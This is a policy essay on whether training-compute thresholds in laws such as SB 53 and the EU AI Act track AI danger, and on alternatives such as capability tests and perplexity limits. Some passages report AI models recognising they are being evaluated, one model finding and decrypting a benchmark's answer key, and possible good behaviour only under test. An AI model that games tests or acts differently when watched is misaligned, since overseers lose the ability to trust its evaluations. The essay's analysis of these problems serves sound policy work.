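| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 (144.7–153.7) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 (146.9–156.9) |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5 came out within six weeks of each other. GPT-4.5 used roughly 110 times as much compute, and their scores are too close to rank one above the other. Yet of the two, only GPT-4.5 exceeds the EU and California thresholds. GPT-5 used perhaps an eighth of Grok 4's compute and led Epoch AI's index for 61 days. Epoch AI calls its figures for both models speculative, but if they are right, GPT-5 would not count as a frontier model under SB 53.

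Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the reduction. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for the later stages, known as post-training. Then they learned to train models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this let them match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, though it stresses that the figure is rough. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly, and applying the new method to a smaller model was faster. One of Epoch AI's analysts, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

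Epoch AI expected training runs to grow again once developers had worked out how to do reasoning training at scale. The runs do seem to have grown, since leading models are now trained with about 10^27 operations.

The most capable models are mostly missing from this comparison. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 led the index with scores of about 161, more than eleven points above DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but Epoch AI had no compute estimate for either. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If these models used about 10^27 operations, compute may still be giving the top models a clear lead.

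Training compute is easiest to estimate for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of those are small and efficient, so the sample is useful for finding capable models below the thresholds. At least a dozen models with estimates under 10^25 FLOP score higher than GPT-4.5. The sample is much less useful for estimating how many models above 10^26 FLOP are mediocre, which a regulator would also need to know.

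### Uncertain compute figures

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 operations in an older list and 3.8 × 10^26 in a newer one. The first figure is below SB 53's threshold and the second is above it. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimated compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates can't be used as evidence that compute predicts capability, because the method assumes that it does. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% below the EU threshold, which is far too close for an outsider to tell whether the model is actually below it.

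A developer has better records but still needs to know which compute to count. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, while SB 53 mentions the original run and later modifications such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^24 operations to generate examples with one model and 8 × 10^24 to train another on them. Its total is above 10^25 only if the compute used to generate the examples counts. Epoch AI raises the harder question of whether the total for the model trained on the examples should also include the compute used to train the larger model that generated them.

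### How fast a threshold ages

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would then take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and about 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A developer could therefore reproduce in 2028 an ability that alarmed legislators in 2025 and stay well below even the EU threshold. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it is 10^26 / *r*^*t* after *t* years.

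| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Time until the requirement falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Published estimates span this whole table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, collects three that are close to threefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that the requirement halves every eight months, or about 2.8-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold, and a study of open models found about threefold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

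Some newer estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, tracks the models that reached each level of capability with less compute than any before them. The compute required fell by a weighted average of about 60-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold.

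The 60-fold rate is implausible over three years, because it implies that a single good data-centre chip from 2023 could reproduce a 10^26 model in under a week. The method also fits each trend line to very few models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho notes that this method has occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The error bars on the published estimates he collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

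In Epoch AI's table, how fast the compute needed for a given score falls depends heavily on which models are compared. In March 2025, two years after the original GPT-4, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored at least as well with about a ninth of the compute, a threefold reduction per year. But a later version of GPT-4, from June 2023, has a slightly lower score, and Gemma 2 27B matched it in June 2024 with a tenth of the compute, a tenfold reduction in one year.

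The source of the savings also matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) experimentally compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 6 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The researchers extrapolated to much larger runs and concluded that the switch to Transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023.

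If they are right, much of the measured progress happened because developers kept enlarging their training runs, and a threshold might become outdated more slowly if those runs stopped growing. But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and Ho doubts that the results can be safely extrapolated another five orders of magnitude. He suspects that much of the progress came from better training data, including data from distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Such savings require a teacher that has already been trained, so abilities may appear first in the largest models and spread to small ones later.

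A regulator can't decide how to update an aging threshold until it knows the threshold's purpose. The number has to fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to cover every model with the abilities that worried legislators in 2025, but it has to rise with the largest training runs if the aim is to cover only the leading models. Those runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that growth continued and training efficiency improved threefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would after three years have to become 3.7 × 10^24 for the first aim and 1.25 × 10^28 for the second, which is more than 3,000 times as high.

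*The Closing Window* (2026) argues for lowering the threshold as training improves, and warns that compute-based rules would stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The Center for Data Innovation wants the definition to stay focused on a few exceptional models. It proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

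### Compute spent on answers

A training threshold doesn't count the compute used to run a model after release, and users can get much more ability from a model by paying for more of that compute. Suppose a model finds a working software exploit in 1% of its attempts. Someone who runs it 300 times and tests every result automatically has about a 95% chance of getting at least one exploit, with no change in the model's training compute.

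Repeated attempts work well for hacking because a computer can check whether an exploit works. Checking a step in a biological protocol may take days in a laboratory, so repeated attempts help less. The compute a model uses when answering therefore probably weakens the link between training compute and danger more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

Developers can also train a model to use a long answer well. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. The effect on thresholds is harder to measure. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) writes that a capability needing 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 in a system that reasons longer or samples many answers, but does not test this. Epoch AI's rough estimate of a tenfold reduction in pre-training compute is better supported. Part of this shift still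 counts toward the legal threshold, because SB 53 includes the compute used for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason.

Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain a useful first screen but can't govern what happens after a model is trained. This gap will probably widen, because the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

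### How many models are above the thresholds?

Epoch AI's list, which stops around mid-2025, identifies 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 also reached that level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, an April 2025 forecast, puts the number at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

The main forecast for the 10^26 threshold is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It projects the compute of the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of a run. It then estimates how much compute other models will use relative to the largest, based on the pattern from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

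| Start of year | Median projection above 10^26 | Range across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | |
| 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| 2028 | 80 | |
| 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Nobody appears to have published a full count for late 2026 to test Epoch AI's projection of 30. Epoch AI's data put Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 above 10^26, and its older list adds Claude Opus 4 as a speculative case. Most leading models released since then have no estimate. Epoch AI made the projection in May 2025, before GPT-5 showed that a developer could take the lead with a smaller training run, so the number could be lower, although unreleased models would raise it.

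These figures cover only "notable" models, and Epoch AI does not count later versions separately, so DeepSeek-R1 and the model it was built from count as one. SB 53 requires a new transparency report whenever a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, so the count would understate the legal workload.

Critics of thresholds often cite the figure of more than 200 models by 2030. The figure is a good argument that a regulator will need more staff or a higher threshold, but it doesn't show that the models are harmless. SB 53 places its main duties on developers rather than individual models, and 200 models might come from 20 companies. Epoch AI leaves the number of developers to future work.

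### From capability to harm

Even a perfect measure of capability would not fully measure risk. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have nearly identical scores. OpenAI runs GPT-5 on its own systems, where it can monitor users and cut them off. DeepSeek released its model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy and fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. A person planning an attack would have good reason to prefer the DeepSeek model, whose training compute Epoch AI places below 10^25 FLOP.

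The nearest thing to a test of biological danger on both sides of a compute threshold comes from the developers. In August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that the model still fell short of its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train. The same month, as a precaution and without definitive evidence, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having reached that level. That model took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Three months earlier, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a similar danger. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for that model is 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

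Taken at face value, these decisions suggest that the biological concern began somewhere between 5 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 operations in mid-2025, below California's threshold and around the EU's. But they are two companies' judgments about three of their own models, and the compute figures for two of the three are speculative. The range has probably changed since then, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5's general score eight months later with less than 10^25 operations. A regulator would want to know whether it also matches GPT-5 on biological tasks.

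The evidence on hacking is better, though nobody has sorted it by compute. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months on a combined measure of cyber capabilities. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its training compute is not public, but Epoch AI estimated that an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-4.7, used 4.4 × 10^24 operations. If GLM-5.3 used a similar amount, a model below both thresholds has matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had about half a year earlier.

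More capable models have not yet produced an obvious rise in everyday cybercrime. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026, after the launch of Claude Fable 5, and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short gap, and the poll is weak evidence about the catastrophes that SB 53 targets, because few people would notice an attack on a power company or a bank until it succeeded.

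Some of the missing evidence may never exist, because regulators can't wait for several mass-casualty attacks and then check how much compute was used to train the models involved. They have to rely on tests of dangerous abilities and judgment about how often people with those abilities would use them.

### What should a regulator's file contain?

An agency could still build a much better case for a threshold than anyone has so far. It would start by choosing a sample of models above and below the proposed threshold and giving them all the same dangerous-capability tests, with the same tools, the same fine-tuning and a high limit on answer length. In an invented example, the agency tests 60 models and finds that 12 can give serious help with a dangerous task.

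| Threshold | Dangerous models covered | Other models covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 11 of 12 | 30 of 48 |
| 10^26 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 48 |
| 10^27 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 48 |

With results like these, the agency could explain how its number relates to the danger, which courts ask about even though they don't demand a perfect number. If developers only have to file a report, covering 30 harmless models adds little burden and 10^25 looks sensible. If they need a licence before release, 30 unnecessary licences are a serious burden, and the agency might choose 10^26 and find another way to catch the four dangerous models below it. The agency could also use the tests to check whether models just below 10^26 differ from those just above it.

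Small samples would limit what the agency could conclude. If it tests 30 models below the threshold and none is dangerous, the share of dangerous models below the threshold could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. The agency should therefore concentrate on the most capable models below the threshold, since a random sample would consist mostly of models that nobody worries about.

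The file should also compare the alternatives on the same data, including other compute figures, a company's research spending, a capability test, and combinations such as compute plus a benchmark score. In a 2024 primer, Cohere suggested that policymakers consider complementary measures, thresholds that change over time, and clearer rules for counting operations. A capability test that does better in this comparison may still work worse in practice if its results are unreliable or arrive too late.

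How often an agency reviews a compute threshold should depend on how fast the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. If the agency accepts a threefold fall between reviews, it can wait a year at a threefold annual rate but less than six months at Ho's tenfold rate. Yearly review, which SB 53 requires, is reasonable at the slower end of the estimates. The agency should also say in advance what would make it change the threshold, such as two models below it passing the same dangerous-capability test.

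None of this is possible without data from developers. Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable models from 2023, and developers disclose less now. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. The three researchers argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent regulators from getting that evidence. They are responding to scholars who want a high evidentiary standard for policies that commit a government heavily. The two positions are compatible if the first rule only requires reports, because good data collected under a rough threshold can justify a better one later.

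Access alone would not be enough, because an agency usually has to show the public what it relied on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, but redactions removed the bulk of its most informative evidence. A regulator could face the same problem if a developer gave it confidential data showing that the compute needed for a dangerous ability was falling faster than outsiders thought.

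If the regulator shortened its review period based on that data, it would have trouble defending the decision in public. It could publish the totals, such as the number of dangerous models on each side of the threshold, and give a court the details under seal. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the documents they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years.

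## Would a capability threshold be easier to defend?

A capability threshold would usually not be easier to defend than a compute threshold. It tracks danger more closely, so a challenger loses its best examples, such as the mediocre model trained with more than 10^26 operations. But a developer can measure a model's abilities only after training, whereas it can count operations in advance, and two careful testers may get different results when they measure the same model.

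When an American court reviews an ordinary statute, it will accept any conceivable reason for the legislature's threshold, so it matters little how closely that threshold tracks the danger. Replacing compute with capability would gain the legislature almost nothing in such a case and would invite new objections about vagueness. The switch makes more sense where judges examine the evidence for a threshold, as they do when an agency sets it or the law burdens speech.

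### Four ways to describe an ability

| Form | Example | When the developer learns its position |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a named test | Invented: 80% or more on a specified biology test | After running the test |
| Performance equal to a reference model | SB 1047, May 2024 version | After a comparison that others may dispute |
| Criteria that officials weigh | EU AI Act, Annex XIII | When the Commission designates the model |
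| Description of dangerous tasks | Executive Order 14110 | After testing, and perhaps only after a lawsuit |

The US Constitution's due process clauses bar the government from punishing people under a law too vague to follow. Courts apply this rule less strictly to economic regulation and civil penalties. In Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, partly because a business can ask officials what a rule means. A frontier AI developer can ask for such clarification at least as easily as the record shop that sued in that case.

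The task description in Executive Order 14110 would still be hard to enforce with fines. It covered models with "high levels of performance" at tasks such as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" to weapons of mass destruction, but did not specify how high the performance or how large the reduction had to be. It also covered models that someone could easily modify to perform that well, so a developer would have to anticipate modifications it had never made. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* contrasts this subjective definition with the order's placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations, which a laboratory could check.

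The May 2024 version of SB 1047 compared models with one trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024, but no publicly known model was that large. A developer would have had to guess how a hypothetical model would score on whichever benchmarks were "commonly used". In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as vague a sentencing law that made judges imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime and estimate its risk. Courts apply a stricter vagueness test to criminal laws like that one, but a developer would certainly cite the case.

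Naming a real model would help, but the regulator would need a working copy, because companies withdraw old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its developer interface within five months of launch.

Annex XIII lists seven criteria and gives them no weights. This causes little trouble when the Commission uses them to designate a model, because the provider receives a decision before its duties begin. But Article 51 also classifies a model as having systemic risk, without any decision, if it has "high impact capabilities" evaluated with appropriate tools and benchmarks. Read literally, this can cover a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations even if its provider has no way of knowing which benchmarks count.

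A score on a named test gives the clearest notice, but only if the rule also specifies the test procedure. In United States v. Chrysler (1998), the government wanted Chrysler to recall about 91,000 cars because their seat-belt anchors had failed a strength test. The cars had passed Chrysler's own test, which placed the block that pulls on the belt in a different position. The safety standard didn't specify the position, so the D.C. Circuit refused to order the recall. An AI test has many more settings than a seat-belt test, including the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools and the time limit.

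### Private test-makers

Academics, non-profits and AI companies write most benchmarks, and a regulator would be tempted to adopt one. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors, but courts do let private bodies help an agency that keeps the final decision. In *Consumers' Research*, the 2025 case about the phone and internet subsidy, the challengers also objected that a private company calculated the size of the charge. The Court rejected this objection because the company only made proposals and the Federal Communications Commission decided.

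An agency could therefore adopt a private benchmark if it examined the benchmark and specified which version applies. If the law let the benchmark's owner add questions or change the scoring without approval, the owner would be deciding who is regulated.

The owner may also have a stake in the result. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the arrangement only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score. A rival covered by a law because of its FrontierMath score would have good reason to object to that arrangement.

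EU law accepts private standards but limits their effect when the public can't read them. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation challenged the EU's method for measuring tar and nicotine, which the law took from standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The testing machine leaves the filter's tiny ventilation holes open, but smokers cover them with their fingers and lips and so inhale more than the machine records. In 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the use of the ISO method but said the standards could not bind the general public, because the EU had not published them in its Official Journal. They could still bind companies that had access to them. By the same reasoning, a privately written capability test could bind AI developers who had access to it.

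### Does the test measure the danger?

A US agency's measuring method must be rationally related to what it measures. In Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA (1994), the Environmental Protection Agency had used a general computer model of how gases spread to classify an industrial chemical as high-risk, although the chemical is solid at room temperature. The D.C. Circuit overturned the classification because the agency had not justified applying the model to that chemical.

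The same objection applies to general benchmarks. A reference-model threshold based on common benchmarks measures general ability, much as compute does, and a high score in mathematics and law doesn't show that a model can help someone grow a virus. Some of the Annex XIII criteria, such as the number of users, measure reach instead. The tasks in Executive Order 14110 most closely match the danger, but nobody can test them directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to build a weapon. Testers use substitutes such as written questions or harmless laboratory work, and the agency would have to justify each one.

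The vacuum-cleaner maker Dyson won a case of this kind in the EU. The Commission's energy labels relied on tests with an empty dust container, which favored machines that lose suction as they fill. The Commission argued that tests with dust inside were not reproducible. In 2018 the General Court annulled the labeling rules because the underlying directive required a method as close as possible to real use.

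American courts have pushed regulators toward precise, repeatable tests. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit delayed an early version of the airbag rule later at issue in *State Farm* because the government had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. The statute required "objective" standards, which the court took to mean that repeating a test under the same conditions must give the same result.

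An AI regulator would also need tests that are both repeatable and realistic. A multiple-choice exam in virology is repeatable but, like the test of an empty vacuum cleaner, unrealistic. A trial in which novices work in a laboratory with a model's help is realistic, but it is slow and expensive and seldom gives the same result twice.

### What goes wrong when people measure models

Tests become too easy as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was for years the standard measure of general knowledge. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. A threshold of 88% would have been beyond every model in early 2023 and would have covered ordinary products two years later. A threshold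 of 95% would be worse, because a model could cross it only by reproducing the exam's mistakes. An agency that kept using a test after it had become too easy would have the same trouble the FCC had when it defended its cable cap with old data.

Test questions also leak into training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It also reviewed a sample of the problems that models often failed and found that nearly 60% had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. A developer could therefore argue that memorized answers had pushed its model's score above a legal threshold, while faulty checks could wrongly exempt another developer by keeping its model's score too low.

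Publishing a test makes leaks more likely, but American courts expect agencies to disclose the data behind a rule. In Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent emission limits back to the EPA partly because the agency had not revealed its test methods in time for comment. An agency could probably publish the procedure and sample questions but keep the actual test questions secret, since courts accept that some tests are worthless once people have seen them. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in Detroit Edison v. NLRB (1979), when it let an employer withhold aptitude-test questions from a union.

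The test set-up can affect a score as much as the model does. In late 2025 Epoch AI reported that changing only the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%. Even a broad index has a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a capability score of 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38. In December 2026 Anthropic published scores on its own version of that index, 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested Claude in its best internal configuration and GPT-6.2 Astra in the public one, so the three-point gap could come partly from the set-up. If a law put the threshold at 178 without specifying the set-up, it would cover Claude but not GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic could make the argument that won Chrysler its case.

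Models can sometimes tell that they are taking a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. In 2026 Anthropic reported that, on two of the 1,266 hard web-search questions in the BrowseComp benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it.

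A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual or perform worse than it can, so a good result proves less. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to clean their exhaust fully only during emissions tests, and the Court of Justice held in 2020 that software of this kind is an illegal "defeat device". But a model may recognize tests without its developer having intended it, so a regulator could not simply treat test recognition as cheating. The regulator would need other evidence, for example from fine-tuning the model to do its best and testing it again.

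### A threshold of 80%

Suppose a law covers any model that can answer 80% of the questions on a biology test. On this test, 95% of results fall within 4 points of a model's true ability. Model X scores 78% and Model Y scores 82%.

X's true ability could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 82%, and Y's from 78% to 86%. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the models, there is about a 16% chance that X's true ability is above the threshold, and the same chance that Y's is below it. If the two errors are also independent, there is about an 8% chance that X is the better model, and only about a 70% chance that the law would classify both correctly.

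A test of about 385 questions would be expected to have an error of 4 points. Reducing the error to 1 point would take 16 times as many questions, or over 6,000. Four runs with fresh questions would reduce it to 2 points, barely small enough to separate X and Y from the threshold. Adding questions would not fix the problems caused by leaked items or a badly chosen scaffold.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar margin of error in Hall v. Florida (2014). Florida used to bar prisoners from arguing that they were too intellectually disabled to execute unless they had scored 70 or below on an IQ test. Freddie Lee Hall scored 71, and the test's margin of error meant a range of 66 to 76. The Court held, five to four, that the state couldn't ignore the error and had to let prisoners within the range present other evidence. The decision rested on the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, so it doesn't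 protect companies, but it is still a good model for a capability rule. The law could require further tests for scores between 76% and 84% before deciding anything.

How much the error matters may depend on the law's wording. If the law covers a model that "can" answer 80% of the questions, Y's lawyers will say that a score of 82% doesn't prove it. If the law covers a model that "scores" 80% on the official test, the score itself triggers the law and the error matters much less. Courts have drawn this distinction in drunk-driving cases. The Nebraska Supreme Court held in 1978 that a breath test must show an illegal alcohol level after allowing for the machine's error. Other states made the reading itself the offence.

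Under rational-basis review, a legislature could use the raw score, because *Murgia* didn't require a perfect measure of a police officer's fitness. An agency would have to explain how it handled error in the score. It would also have to say how many runs count, since a developer that could run the test five times and report the lowest score would have about a 59% chance of getting Y below 80%.

An EU regulator would also need the legal power to allow for measurement error. After the Volkswagen scandal, the Commission introduced emissions tests on real roads and, to allow for uncertainty, let diesel cars emit up to 2.1 times the legal limit at first. The General Court annulled this allowance in 2018 because the Commission had in effect changed a limit set by Parliament and the Council. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2022, but only because the cities that brought the case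 had no right to sue.

### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based on a different measurement, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, and he included the company's own figures. Developers would agree not to cross a common limit until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

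Testers compute the score on text that the model has not seen. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the testers record the probability *p* it gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so better predictions give a lower perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2.

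On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the idea company policy in the post *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

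Perplexity has advantages as a legal measure. It is a single number, and it saturates more slowly than an exam. A developer can also calculate it after pre-training, before the later stages that turn the model into a useful product, which partly addresses the objection that capability is known too late.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the essay by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the figures for OpenAI's models.

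| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

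Evidence from outside the two companies supports the same conclusion. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

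Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. A developer could change how training winds down, or train for a slightly different objective, and make its loss look worse without harming the finished product. The developer gives up almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. Making a capability score look worse means selling a worse product or lying. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives some actual text a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch such tricks but think it may be unclear what counts as gaming, for example when a company changes how it splits text into tokens.

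The last drawback is that developers who can't improve pre-training would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a flaw in one reward can teach a model bad habits. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, misbehavior scores were lower for models with stronger pre-trained versions, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for recognizing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only because it recognized the tests.

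Not all the critics reject the idea. Larsen et al. would welcome a perplexity limit alongside other measures if a third party judged compliance. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

An agency couldn't adopt perplexity as it stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on the tokenizer and the data. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published numbers are plainly on different scales, since Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761 in 2026. A rule would have to specify the text and the units, and keep the text secret so that nobody could train on it. Even then, a challenger would cite GPT-4.5 and o3 to dispute the connection between perplexity and danger.

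### Compute first, tests second

Most serious proposals combine measures. Suppose the hypothetical agency from earlier, which tested 60 models and found 12 dangerous, now has a cheaper routine test that flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Design | Dangerous models covered, of 12 | Harmless models covered, of 48 | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 | 11 | 30 | 0 |
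| Compute above 10^26 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Test alone | 11 | 5 | 60 |
| Compute above 10^25, then the test | 10 | 3 | 41 |
| Compute above 10^26, then the test | 7 | 1 | 18 |
| Compute above 10^26, or failing the test | 12 | 14 | 42 |

Using compute as a filter and a test as confirmation works best for heavy duties such as a licence. With the filter at 10^25, this design misses one dangerous model that the test alone would catch, but it means 19 fewer tests for the agency and spares smaller developers from being tested. The last design, which resembles the May version of SB 1047, misses almost no dangerous models but covers more harmless ones, so it suits light duties such as reporting.

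A developer can also use a test to show that its model should not be covered, as in the EU's rebuttal procedure. The developer then bears the risk of error. If an agency must prove that a model's ability is at least 80%, Model Y may avoid coverage despite scoring 82%. If the developer must prove that its model's ability is below 80%, Model X stays covered despite scoring 78%. A legislature worried about mass casualties could reasonably prefer to put the burden on the developer. That rule would also be easier to defend, because the developer has the model, the records and the best testing equipment.

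All of these designs need a compute filter that still catches the models worth testing. On December 4 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes the later training stages. Vladimir Nesov, commenting there, thinks the largest models, such as Fable, probably exceeded 10^26. The disclosure is hard to reconcile with the estimate that leading models use about 10^27, unless that estimate holds only for other companies or for the very largest models.

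This weakens 10^26 operations as a first filter, even though a court would still uphold it under rational-basis review. Under SB 53, a company that trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but its smaller models need no transparency report, however capable. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. He adds that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and synthetic data.

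The law could therefore use a filter based on a company's total research compute or spending, and Anthropic's June framework already includes a spending test. Companies above the line would have to run the government's tests on their strongest models, and the results would determine which models carried heavier duties. Each developer would know from its accounts whether it had to test, which would remove most of the vagueness problem. The filter would still miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model, so the law would need to let officials designate one by a reasoned decision, with duties starting only afterwards.

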